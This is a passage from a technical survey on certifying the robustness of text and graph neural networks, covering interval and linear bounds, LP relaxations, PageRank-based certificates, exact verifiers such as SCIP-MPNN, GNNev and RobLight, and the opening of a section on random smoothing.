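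The next layer computes weighted sums. A sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end, and smallest in the opposite case. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends gives the new range. Some text networks also multiply two uncertain numbers, in which case Jia and colleagues multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. The input gets a certificate if the lower end of the correct class's score is above the upper end of every other class's.

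An invented classifier with one number per word shows the steps. The review is "good film". The word "good" has the value 2 and may become "fine" (1) or "great" (3), while "film" has the value 0 and may become "movie" (1). From the two values $x_1$ and $x_2$ the network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

$$s_{\text{pos}} = h_1 + 2, \qquad s_{\text{neg}} = h_2.$$

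The inputs lie in $[1,3]$ and $[0,1]$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie in $[0,3]$. This puts the positive score in $[2,5]$ and the negative score in $[0,3]$. The lower bound on the margin is $2 - 3 = -1$, which is negative, so these bounds do not certify the prediction.

Yet the review is robust, because the gap equals $3 - 2x_2$ in all six versions, which is at least 1. The bound fails because it computes the interval for each score separately. The positive score is lowest when the first word is "fine" and the negative score is highest when it is "great", but no sentence has both words in the same place.

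The box also ignores the budget, since it lets every word change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues fix this with a different starting shape. They list the versions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ that differ from the original $x$ by one replacement, and push each one away from $x$ by a factor equal to the budget $\delta$:

$$v^{(m)} = x + \delta\,\big(p^{(m)} - x\big).$$

A sentence with $\delta$ replacements at different positions is the average of $\delta$ of these points, because the changes to its vector add up. The shape with corners at $x$ and the points $v^{(m)}$ therefore contains every sentence within the budget. The first layer's outputs reach their extremes at corners, so the method runs that layer on each corner, records the smallest and largest values, and uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

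With a budget of one, the corners in the example are $(2,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Now $h_1$ is in $[1,3]$ and $h_2$ is in $[0,2]$, so the positive score is at least 3 and the negative score is at most 2, which certifies the prediction. With a budget of two, the corners move out to $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(2,2)$, although no allowed word has the value 0 or 4 in first position. The score bounds overlap again, so they no longer certify the prediction.

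### Rules for editing strings

Zhang and colleagues extended this construction to their editing rules, each of which may apply up to a set number of times. They list the strings that a single use of any rule can produce and scale the changes by the total number of uses allowed. Suppose one rule moves a letter back in the alphabet, another moves a letter forward, and each may apply once. For the string "cc", the resulting shape contains the allowed strings "bd" and "db". It also contains "bb", which would need the backward rule twice. A certificate for this shape is still valid, but it is harder to get because it must also cover strings that the limits exclude.

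The construction works only for rules that keep the string's length. A deletion moves every later character one place, so a range for one position would have to cover characters from other positions. Zhang and colleagues' training method, A3T, therefore uses bounds for replacements and searches for damaging insertions and deletions. The search gives no proof for those edits. The first layer must also compute weighted sums of the whole input, as in a convolutional network. This excludes recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time.

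### Linear bounds

Interval ranges tend to widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges gave no usable certificate for BERT, a deep language network, because they grow exponentially with depth.

Linear bounds lose less information because they enclose each quantity between two linear functions of the input rather than two fixed numbers. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, built a tool that derives such functions for almost any network, either by working forward from the input or by substituting backward from the output. In the "good film" example, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ are never negative on the box, so neither maximum has any effect. Backward substitution then gives the gap $3 - 2x_2$ exactly, and its minimum of 1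 certifies the prediction even when both words may change. If a ReLU's input could have either sign, the tool has to replace the ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which loosens the bound.

A linear bound is also easy to minimise under a budget, because each word contributes its own term to the sum. Let $a_i$ be the coefficients for the vector at position $i$, $e(w)$ the vector of word $w$, and $g_{i,j}$ the smallest total over the first $i$ words when $j$ of them have changed. Then

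$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big( g_{i-1,j} + a_i \cdot e(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w' \in S(w_i)} a_i \cdot e(w') \Big).$$

The left option keeps word $i$, and the right option replaces it with its most harmful synonym. Filling in a table with one row per word and one column per replacement gives the exact minimum of the linear function without listing any combinations.

### Using the budget at a graph node

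To bound the effect of edge edits on a node, Liu and colleagues divide its possible neighbours into those the attacker cannot remove, those it can delete and those it can add. The previous layer gives a range for each neighbour's contribution, and the method uses these ranges to bound the sum, mean or maximum after at most $s$ edits.

Their example has a budget of one. The permanent neighbour has the range $[0,1]$, the two deletable ones have $[2,3]$ and $[3,5]$, and the two that the attacker could add have $[-3,4]$ and $[-2,2]$. The table compares plain bounds, which ignore the budget, with bounds that use it. Their example does not include the sum, but its row follows from the same five ranges.

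| Aggregate | Plain bounds | Bounds with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |
| Sum | −5 to 15 | 2 to 13 |

The plain lower bound for the mean comes from deleting both deletable neighbours and adding both new ones, which takes four edits and gives $(0 - 3 - 2)/3 = -1.67$. If only one edit is allowed, the most harmful choice is to add the neighbour with the range $[-3,4]$, so the mean is at least $(0 + 2 + 3 - 3)/4 = 0.5$. For the maximum, the most harmful single edit is to delete the neighbour with the range $[3,5]$. The neighbour with the range $[2,3]$ remains, so the maximum is at least 2.

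Bounding the mean takes an extra step because edits change the number of neighbours as well as the total. Liu and colleagues consider each way of splitting the budget between deletions and additions. Each split fixes the number of neighbours, so the lowest mean comes from keeping and adding those with the smallest lower ends. They prove that their bounds for the mean and the maximum are the tightest possible for the given ranges. The formula for sums, which they take from Hojny and colleagues, can be looser. In this example it gives a lower end of 0 instead of 2, because it counts the deleted neighbour at its lower end, 3, and then subtracts its upper end, 5.

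Even the tightest bound at one node can become loose over a whole network. Each calculation assumes that the attacker uses the budget in the worst way for one entry of one node's vector. Other entries and nodes may have different worst-case edits, but the next layer combines all these worst cases as if they could happen together. Liu and colleagues found that the ranges widened considerably with each layer, most of all for sums. They use the bounds to speed up an exact solver, not as certificates.

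### Relaxation and duality for node attributes

Zügner and Günnemann keep more of these connections by treating the whole network as one optimisation problem. Their certificates cover changes to binary node attributes, such as whether a paper contains a given word. The attacker may flip at most $q$ attributes at any node and $Q$ in total, and the edges stay fixed. Because a node's label depends only on nearby nodes, they first discard the rest of the graph.

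Two things make the exact minimum hard to find. One is the ReLU function. If its input $z$ lies between $R < 0$ and $S > 0$, they let its output $h$ be any number that satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(z - R)}{S - R}.$$

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the true function. For $R = -1$ and $S = 3$, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. The other obstacle is that attributes must be 0 or 1, so Zügner and Günnemann allow every value in between. The result is a linear program, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Its minimum cannot be higher than the true margin, because it allows everything the original problem allowed and more. They also prove that the linear program always has an optimal solution in which every attribute is 0 or 1, so all the looseness comes from the triangles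 and none from allowing fractional attributes.

Solving a large linear program for every node would be slow, so the method uses its dual, a companion maximisation problem. Any permitted solution of the dual, even one far from the best, gives a lower bound on the original program's minimum, and a positive bound certifies the node's prediction. Choosing the dual solution with a fixed formula instead of optimising it reduced the average certified budget by just 0.54 attributes on the citation network Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

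The dual can also be used to find likely attacks. For a given guess, solving the budget terms means picking the $q$ most harmful flips at each node and then the $Q$ most harmful of those. Running the real network with these flips sometimes changes the label, which proves the node is not robust. On the three citation networks, at most 30 percent of nodes had neither a certificate nor such a counterexample at any budget.

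More recent bounds for the same kind of change are tighter and faster to compute, according to *Certifying robustness of graph convolutional networks for node perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2026).

### Why uncertain edges are harder

The linear program works because the edges are fixed. A node that adds up its neighbours computes

$$\sum_u a_{uv}\, h_u,$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if there is an edge from $u$ to $v$ and 0 otherwise. If the edges are known, each $a_{uv}$ is just a number and the sum is linear in the vectors $h_u$. If the edges can change, the sum multiplies two unknowns. Such a product is not linear. It is 0 when $a = 0$ and $h = 0$, and 2 when $a = 1$ and $h = 2$, but halfway between these points it is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, where a linear function would give 1.

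In the first layer, the node attributes may be known, so the sum is linear in the edge variables. From the second layer on, each $h_u$ also depends on edges, so the sum contains products of edge variables. Many networks also divide by the number of neighbours, which the same edits change.

Interval methods handle the product by allowing for both cases. If $h$ lies in $[l,u]$ and the edge may be missing, the contribution lies in $[\min(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. This interval is valid, but it doesn't record whether the edge was present, so the bounds at a later layer may count the same edge as present in one place and absent in another. Liu and colleagues class most earlier certificates for edge edits as approximate, including the one Jin and colleagues published in 2020.

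Zonotope methods can keep track of the shared edge. A zonotope is the set of all points one can reach from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of the factors. Take an edge variable $a = (1 + \beta)/2$ and a node value $h = 1 + \alpha$, with both factors between −1 and 1. Their product is

$$a h = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \alpha + \beta + \alpha\beta),$$

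which a polynomial zonotope can represent exactly, including the term $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta$ appears again in another node's vector, the method still treats it as the same edge. The price is that the number of terms grows as the layers multiply them, and the ReLU function still needs an approximation.

Some recent work on graph verification avoids the problem by leaving the edges in place. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verify networks that predict voltages in power grids. Each edge's attributes, such as a power line's conductance, can be uncertain, but every line stays connected. Because their networks add edge attributes to the neighbours' vectors instead of multiplying by them, the aggregation remains linear. The method computes it exactly and introduces error only at the ReLU steps.

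This gives tighter results than CORA, a toolbox that uses polynomial zonotopes. Tumlin and colleagues certified 45 of 81 protein graphs from ENZYMES against small numerical changes to node attributes, while CORA certified 37, but their method took 8 seconds per graph and CORA took 0.16. The comparison does not show which method would do better if edges could appear or disappear. A certificate for a 1 percent change in a line's conductance also does not cover the loss of the line, which is a structural edit.

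### An exact certificate based on PageRank

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, made edge edits tractable by studying a different kind of classifier, which first computes each node's class scores from that node's attributes alone and then mixes the scores along the edges. Edge edits therefore change the mixing weights but not the scores being mixed.

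The weights come from personalised PageRank. Imagine a walker who starts at the node $t$ to be labelled. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The weight $\pi_t(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $u$. If $H_{u,k}$ is the score of class $k$ at node $u$ before mixing, the gap at $t$ is

$$\sum_u \pi_t(u)\,\big(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}\big).$$

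For a small example, let $\alpha = 0.5$ and suppose $t$ has a single outgoing edge, to $u$, which links back to $t$. The walker spends two thirds of the time at $t$ and one third at $u$. If the score gaps before mixing are 2 at $t$ and 1 at $u$, the gap after mixing is $5/3$. A third node $w$ also links back to $t$ and has a gap of −5 before mixing. Adding an edge from $t$ to $w$ lowers the gap after mixing to $2/3$. If the attacker also deletes the edge from $t$ to $u$, the gap falls to $-1/3$ and the label changes.

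Finding the worst edits now means steering the walker toward nodes that favour the rival class. Bojchevski and Günnemann do this with policy iteration, a standard method for sequences of decisions. It starts with any set of edits and solves a system of linear equations to find how much the walker collects on average from each starting point. At every node it then chooses the edits that help the attacker most, up to the local budget, and repeats both steps until the choices stop changing. With local budgets alone, this finds the exact worst case in polynomial time. The worst edits are the same whichever node the walker starts from, so one run for each pair of classes checks every node in the graph.

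A global budget removes this advantage, because an edit at one node leaves fewer for the others. The problem becomes NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound from a relaxed version instead. One could still use the exact method by ignoring the global limit, but this would assume a very strong attacker, who could make 2,708 edits in Cora at once with one edit per node.

Schuchardt and colleagues extended the policy iteration, among other methods, to handle separate edge costs. The original and extended versions apply only to classifiers whose scores are linear in PageRank, so they do not cover the message-passing networks of Liu and colleagues, which apply a ReLU after each exchange between neighbours.

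### Training against the bounds

Bounds can also guide training, because they change smoothly enough with the network's weights for ordinary training methods to improve them. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell(x) + \kappa\, u(x),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the usual loss on the original text and $u(x)$ is an upper bound on the loss after any allowed edit. They start with $\kappa = 0$ and a box shrunk to the original words, then gradually increase both. They also train a layer that adjusts the word vectors before the method draws the box, so that sets of similar words fit into boxes with less empty space.

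Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a similar loss. On three tasks, they tested every allowed edit to measure how much training against the bounds changed true robust accuracy.

| Task and edit budget | Training | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 typos | normal | 79.8% | 10.3% |
| Film reviews, 3 typos | with bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews, 3 synonyms | normal | 84.8% | 69.8% |
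| Film reviews, 3 synonyms | with bounds | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| News articles, 2 typos | normal | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| News articles, 2 typos | with bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points in each task, and robust accuracy rose by 7 to 63 points. In the synonym task, the normally trained network was already robust on 69.8 percent of reviews, but interval bounds failed to certify most of them. Training against the bounds made the network somewhat more robust and much easier to verify. Even without that training, word vectors that place synonyms close together increased the number of reviews the bounds could certify by up to 33.2 percent.

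Clean accuracy can fall much more when the bounds are loose. Zhang and colleagues trained a character-level classifier of film reviews using only bounds, allowing one swap of neighbouring letters and one wrong key. Its true robust accuracy rose from 23.0 to 47.0 percent, but its clean accuracy fell from 77.0 to 58.8 percent. Training with both bounds and a search for damaging swaps kept clean accuracy above 70 percent.

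For graphs, Zügner and Günnemann add a training penalty whenever a node's dual bound falls below a target. For unlabelled nodes, they use the network's own predictions as labels and set a lower target to avoid overconfidence in wrong predictions. With up to 12 attribute changes, the share of certified predictions rose from 54 to 91 percent on Cora-ML, from 17 to 76 percent on Citeseer and from 15 to 63 percent on PubMed. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes stayed within a percentage point of its earlier value.

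These shares include stable predictions that are wrong, but together with clean accuracy they still bound the verified score. On Citeseer, clean accuracy over all nodes was about 70 percent before this training and 71 percent after it, so the verified score was at most 17 percent before and at least 47 percent after.

Such a gain does not necessarily mean that the network became more robust by the same amount. Xu and colleagues applied three verifiers to one normally trained Transformer, a network built on attention, with a clean accuracy of 82.0 percent on film reviews. With one synonym replacement allowed, intervals certified 0.6 percent of the reviews, forward linear bounds 60.6 percent, and a combination of forward and backward bounds 65.0 percent. None of the three verifiers certified more than 0.6 percent for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 84.9 percent clean accuracy.

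Xu and colleagues also trained Transformers against interval bounds. These networks had an average clean accuracy of 78.4 percent, and intervals certified 76.6 percent of the reviews, so their true robust accuracy was between those two figures. Measured by intervals alone, this training raised verified accuracy by 76 points. But the better verifier had shown that the normally trained network was robust to one replacement on at least 65.0 percent of the reviews, and its true robust accuracy could not exceed its clean accuracy of 82.0 percent. For one replacement, training therefore improved true robust accuracy by at most 13.4 points, and may have reduced it by up to 5.4.

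## How can a verifier settle every case exactly, and at what cost?

Bounds leave some inputs undecided, with neither a certificate nor a damaging edit. An exact verifier keeps searching such an input's perturbation set until it finds a damaging edit or proves that none exists. Three tools do this for graph neural networks when the input graph's edges can change: SCIP-MPNN (Hojny and colleagues, 2024), GNNev (2025) and RobLight (2025).

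### Why some inputs take so long

Finding a damaging set of edge edits is an NP-complete problem. Running the network on the edited graph is a quick way to check a proposed answer, but a method that always found an answer quickly would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, prove the problem is NP-complete using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

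Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 10. The proof turns them into a graph in which a node $v$ has four incoming edges, from nodes with the attributes 3, 5, 6 and −10. The attacker may delete up to three of these edges, so at least one remains. The network adds up the attributes that still reach $v$ and computes two class scores from the total $T$:

$$s_1 = \tfrac12, \qquad s_2 = \max(0, T) + \max(0, -T) = |T|.$$

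Before any deletion $T = 4$, so class 2 wins. Class 1 can win only if $T = 0$, which requires keeping the −10 and other numbers that add up to 10. No selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 10, so the prediction is robust. If the target were 8 instead, deleting the edge from the 6 would leave $3 + 5 - 8 = 0$ and change the label. A verifier that handled every graph of this kind quickly would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

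This proof uses the same two-layer network for every list of numbers, so the problem remains hard even when the network is small and fixed. The result also holds for networks that average over neighbours. For networks that take the maximum over neighbours, the proof needs a network that grows with the list of numbers.

Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, any exact verifier will be very slow on some inputs. Evaluators therefore set a time limit and accept that some inputs stay undecided. A list of deleted edges is enough to show that a prediction is not robust, but no comparably short proof of robustness is known for the general case.

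The hardness result concerns budgets that grow with the number of changeable edges. If the budget stays at one or two edits, a verifier can try every possible combination of edits. For a small molecule, a network can quickly process every version within two edge flips. Larger budgets or graphs require an exact tool.

### Turning the question into constraints

SCIP-MPNN and GNNev translate the search into a mixed-integer program, a set of constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They then pass it to a general-purpose solver.

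Each changeable edge gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. The neighbour at the other end contributes $a \cdot h$, where $h$ is an entry of its vector, and this product of two unknowns is what defeats the linear programs used for attributes. The encoding replaces it with a new variable $z$. If $h$ is known to lie between $l \le 0$ and $u \ge 0$, four linear constraints are enough:

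$$l\,a \;\le\; z \;\le\; u\,a,$$

$$h - u(1-a) \;\le\; z \;\le\; h - l(1-a).$$

The top line forces $z$ to be 0 when $a = 0$, and the bottom line forces $z$ to equal $h$ when $a = 1$. The constraints therefore include or exclude the neighbour's contribution exactly.

The ReLU function gets a similar switch. Suppose its input $y$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. With a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1, the output $h$ satisfies

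$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge y, \qquad h \le u\,s, \qquad h \le y - l(1-s).$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives $h = 0$ and allows only nonpositive inputs, while $s = 1$ gives $h = y$ and allows only nonnegative inputs. If $s$ could take fractional values, these constraints would describe the triangle that Zügner and Günnemann use in their relaxation.

The budget is a plain sum. If $p_e$ is 1 when edge $e$ differs from the original graph and 0 otherwise, then

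$$\sum_{e} p_e \le \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{e \text{ into } v} p_e \le \delta_v \ \text{ for every node } v.$$

The final constraint in GNNev requires some rival class to score at least as high as the predicted class. Any solution that satisfies every constraint is therefore a successful attack, and its edge variables show which edges to change. If the solver proves that no solution exists (reported as "infeasible"), the prediction is robust.

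Mean aggregation needs one more variable, because the number of neighbours depends on the edges. Liu and colleagues add this number as a variable and require that its product with the mean equal the sum of the contributions. For the maximum, they use a function built into the solver.

The solver works by branch and bound. It first lets every 0/1 variable take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no attack. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, creates one subproblem where it is 0 and another where it is 1, and repeats the process on each.

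The tightness of the bounds $l$ and $u$ affects how much branching this takes. Suppose a neighbour's value is $h = 3$ and the solver tries $a = 0.7$. With the loose bounds 0 and 10, $z$ can be anything from 0 to 3. If the upper bound is 3 instead of 10, the constraints $z \le 3a$ and $z \ge h - 3(1-a)$ fix $z$ at 2.1, so the solver has less to explore.

### SCIP-MPNN: bounds from the graph's structure

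Hojny and colleagues built SCIP-MPNN on SCIP, an open-source solver, and focused on these bounds. Their "static" version computes the bounds once, using the local budget at each node. The "aggressive" version recomputes them during the search, because each decision about an edge fixes part of the graph and may use some of the budget. In their example, a node in a six-node graph has a budget of three edits. Bounds that ignore the budget put the node's next value between −9 and 9, and the static version narrows this to between −4 and 9. Once the search has decided four of the edges, the aggressive version narrows it to between −1 and 4.

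On the protein graphs of ENZYMES, static tightening cut SCIP's average time from 606 to 231 seconds. Aggressive tightening, which recomputes the bounds, averaged 246 seconds, so recomputing saved no time there, but on the robust MUTAG cases it cut the average from 336 to 238 seconds. Hojny and colleagues also tried tightening each bound by solving a separate linear program. Computing the bounds this way took 6,045 seconds per graph and reduced the solving time by only five seconds.

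Their main experiment used three-layer networks and allowed edges to be both added and deleted. They verified each graph at ten global budgets, from 1 to 10 percent of its edges, and left out cases where the solvers disagreed. Of the remaining graph-budget pairs, 44 of 1,589 were robust on MUTAG and 3,549 of 5,915 on ENZYMES. A graph that is robust at all ten budgets can be counted ten times in these totals.

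The 60 percent share on ENZYMES also depends on unusually strict local budgets. A node with the most edges in its graph could have up to two edges changed, a node with one edge fewer could have one changed, and all others could have none. An added or deleted edge counts against the budgets of both its nodes, so edges between most pairs of nodes could not be changed. Raising every nonzero local budget by one, and allowing changes at slightly less connected nodes, reduced the robust share to 27 percent. Loosening the budgets by the same amount again reduced it to 10 percent.

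For node classification, Hojny and colleagues allowed only deletions, with a global budget of ten and a local budget of five. Every version of their tool settled every node for their two-layer networks, taking under half a second on average. Predictions were robust for 2,223 of 2,708 nodes on Cora and 2,917 of 3,312 on CiteSeer.

### GNNev: one layer at a time

A node's label depends on more of the graph with each additional layer, so encoding the full network can produce a very large program. GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, avoids this where possible by starting with the last layer. It first encodes only that layer and the condition that a rival class wins, letting the values from the preceding layer vary freely within their computed bounds. If this small program is infeasible, the prediction is robust. If it has a solution, GNNev adds the preceding layer and repeats the check.

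Each added layer rules out some solutions that the real network could never produce. A solution therefore counts as an attack only after the program includes every layer. The solver also keeps the information it derived in earlier rounds.

Working backwards saves a moderate amount of time. With sum aggregation and two deletions allowed, it reduced the average time per node from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds on Cora and from 13.4 to 10.1 seconds on CiteSeer. It helps most with robust predictions, because only their checks can finish early.

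Liu and colleagues also compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks, running both on Gurobi, a commercial solver. With two deletions allowed on Cora, GNNev averaged 5.1 seconds and SCIP-MPNN averaged 13.9 seconds. GNNev handles mean and maximum aggregation and changes to node attributes, none of which SCIP-MPNN's released interface supports.

### RobLight: branching with a fast test

Lu and colleagues' tool, RobLight, branches directly on edges instead of using a general-purpose solver. It runs a fast test on each branch, and the test may find an attack, rule one out or return "unknown".

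1. Mark every changeable edge as undecided, and set the remaining budget to $\Delta$.
2. Put all undecided edges in their original state and run the network. If the label changes, this graph is an attack and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, compute bounds on the final scores that hold for every way of settling the undecided edges. If the predicted class is certain to beat every rival, close the branch.
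4. If the result is still unknown, pick an undecided edge and create two branches. One changes the edge and reduces the remaining budget by one. The other keeps the edge as it was and leaves the budget alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 in each branch, beginning with the one that changed the edge. If every branch closes, the prediction is robust.

A branch with no budget left contains only one allowed graph, so running the network in step 2 settles it. Every split leaves one fewer undecided edge, so the search must end.

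The subset-sum graph with attributes 3, 5, 6 and −10 shows how this saves work. At the start, the total $T$ can be anywhere from −10 to 14, so the bounds cannot exclude zero. Suppose the search first splits on the edge from the −10. In the branch that deletes this edge, two deletions remain, so at least one positive number stays. $T$ is then at least 3, which excludes zero and closes the branch.

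If the −10 stays, $T$ ranges from −10 to 4, so the search splits on the 6. Deleting the 6 leaves $T$ at −2 or below, which closes the branch. Keeping it gives a range from −4 to 4 and requires a split on the 5. Deleting the 5 puts $T$ at −1 or below, and keeping it puts $T$ at 1 or above, so both branches close. The search has proved robustness with seven rounds of tests, while the perturbation set contains 15 graphs.

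RobLight uses several methods to do less computation in each round or to need fewer rounds. It stores the values from the previous round and updates only those that an edge can affect. It splits first on edges close to the target node, which tend to matter most. For sums and means, it also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weights before aggregating. This prevents it from treating an edge as present for one entry of the vector and absent for another when it computes the bounds.

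Lu and colleagues measured these refinements on four-layer networks with a budget of ten, using only cases that every version could solve. On Cora with sum aggregation, the full tool averaged 0.002 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for a version without the refinements. Using the budget to tighten the bounds made almost no difference, although the same idea had made SCIP much faster.

The number of search rounds still grows exponentially with the number of changeable edges, $|F|$. On those Cora cases, it was typically about $2^{0.29(|F|+1)}$, and each round took about five microseconds. At that rate, 40 changeable edges would take 0.02 seconds, 80 would take a minute and 100 would take nearly an hour. These are rough projections from easy cases, but they show that a modest increase in $|F|$ can push the search past a time limit.

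### How the tools compare

Lu and colleagues tested the tools on four-layer networks with 32 entries in each hidden vector. On Cora they verified all 2,708 nodes at budgets of one, two, five and ten deletions, for a total of 10,832 tasks for each kind of aggregation. Each task had a limit of 300 seconds. The times below are averages over the tasks that each tool finished.

| Aggregation | RobLight, solved | RobLight, time | GNNev, solved | GNNev, time |
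|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |

The unfinished tasks greatly affect the share of predictions proved stable. With sum aggregation and ten deletions, GNNev proved 964 predictions stable and left 708 undecided, so its results alone place the true share between 35.6 and 61.7 percent. For the same network, RobLight proved 1,451 predictions stable and left six undecided, which narrows the range to between 53.6 and 53.8 percent. Both tools are exact in principle, but only RobLight came close to an exact answer within the time limit.

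Adding a fourth layer appears to have made the task much harder for GNNev. In the three-layer experiments by Liu and colleagues, it solved all 10,832 Cora tasks at the same four budgets when checking a single rival class. With four layers, it solved 7,509 tasks of the same kind. The two experiments used different trained networks and computers, so depth may not explain the whole drop. But the bounds also suggest that depth makes the task harder. In three-layer sum networks on Cora, the average gap between lower and upper bounds grew about twelvefold per layer, from 0.58 after the first to 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third.

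Of the two solver-based tools, GNNev did better at three layers, but SCIP-MPNN, this time running on SCIP, solved more of the four-layer tasks with a single rival class (8,912).

For classifiers of whole graphs, Lu and colleagues allowed edges to be added as well as deleted. RobLight settled all 1,128 MUTAG tasks with sum aggregation, and SCIP-MPNN settled 478 within ten minutes each. When only a single edit is allowed, a typical molecule has about 154 versions, yet SCIP-MPNN finished just 104 of 188 molecules and took an average of 285 seconds on those. RobLight finished all 188 in an average of 0.04 seconds. Lu and colleagues attribute RobLight's advantage to its use of the network's structure, which a general solver cannot exploit when the network is encoded as a long list of constraints.

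The networks were also fragile in these tests. With sum aggregation, 53 of the 188 MUTAG predictions survived every possible one-edit change, two survived every pair of edits, and none survived every set of five edits when the local budget was also five. On ENZYMES, RobLight proved 109 of 600 predictions stable against any one edit when it checked every rival class.

Evidence is mixed on which aggregation is most robust. Liu and colleagues found that three-layer networks using the mean were markedly less robust to deletions on Cora than those using the sum or maximum. In the four-layer tests, 2,173 predictions remained stable under one deletion with the mean, compared with 2,126 with the sum and 2,179 with the maximum. The three-layer difference may therefore come from the particular networks rather than the mean itself.

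### A robustness curve for Cora

RobLight can also find the largest number of deletions that a prediction withstands. Lu and colleagues did this for every Cora node, with a limit of 600 seconds. For the four-layer sum network, 17 of the 2,708 nodes timed out and 580 changed label after a single well-chosen deletion. The other 2,111 predictions, or 78.0 percent, were proved stable at a budget of one. Of these, 349 did not withstand a second deletion, which leaves 65.1 percent at a budget of two. Repeating the subtraction for larger budgets gives the percentage proved stable at each budget.

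| Deletions allowed | Predictions proved stable | Share of all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,111 | 78.0% |
| 2 | 1,762 | 65.1% |
| 3 | 1,590 | 58.7% |
| 4 | 1,496 | 55.2% |
| 5 | 1,457 | 53.8% |
| 6 | 1,450 | 53.5% |
| 7 | 1,448 | 53.5% |
| 8 | 1,447 | 53.4% |

Counting all 17 time-outs as stable would raise each share by only 0.6 points, so the curve is almost exact. It also matches the separate tests at fixed budgets of one, two and five, which settled every node and found 78.5, 65.6 and 54.3 percent of predictions stable, respectively. Testing a single budget is easier than finding the largest budget at which a prediction stays stable, so an evaluator who needs a score at only one budget can have fewer time-outs.

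The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens because the attacker runs out of edges to delete. Nodes in Cora have two incoming edges on average, and a node with none is stable under deletion in any network. If the attacker could also add edges, the curve could keep falling.

All these figures measure stability. Verified robust accuracy counts only stable predictions that are also correct, and only on test nodes, whereas half of the nodes here were used to train or choose the model. Checking each stable test prediction against its label would give the exact figure with almost no extra computation.

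### Limits as of 2026

Exact verification of edge edits still works only for small networks. Lu and colleagues knew of no tool with reported exact results beyond four layers and 32 entries per hidden vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev, but RobLight cannot handle changes to node attributes. It also produces no record of its proof that a separate program could check, whereas methods based on mixed-integer programming can in principle produce one.

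On large graphs, most exact results cover only deletions, because deletions can involve only the edges already near a node, while an added edge could come from almost any node in the graph. GNNev's results for additions on Cora are exact only for the one possible new edge per node that its evaluators tested.

Newer work has extended verification to problems other than structural edits. Tumlin and colleagues' September 2026 method handles uncertain attributes on a fixed graph, but it is not exact. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* uses a mixed-integer program to certify against an attacker who changes the labels of training data.

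## How do random smoothing and voting certify a prediction?

Exact verifiers and most bounds follow a classifier's arithmetic layer by layer, so they depend on its design and slow down as it grows. Random smoothing and voting use only the labels a classifier returns, so they work with a network of any size. However, they certify a new classifier that takes a vote among many of the original classifier's answers, not the original classifier used on its own.

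For a graph, let $x$ be a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of nodes that an attacker may connect or disconnect. A random copy $\phi(x)$ keeps each entry with probability $\beta$ and flips it otherwise. The original network, called the base classifier $f$, labels the copies, and the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(\phi(x)) = c\big].$$

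The probability on the right is the vote share of class $c$. An attacker who changes $x$ to $x'$ changes how likely each copy is, but every copy of $x'$ could also have come from $x$. This limits how much the vote shares can change.

### The worst possible base classifier

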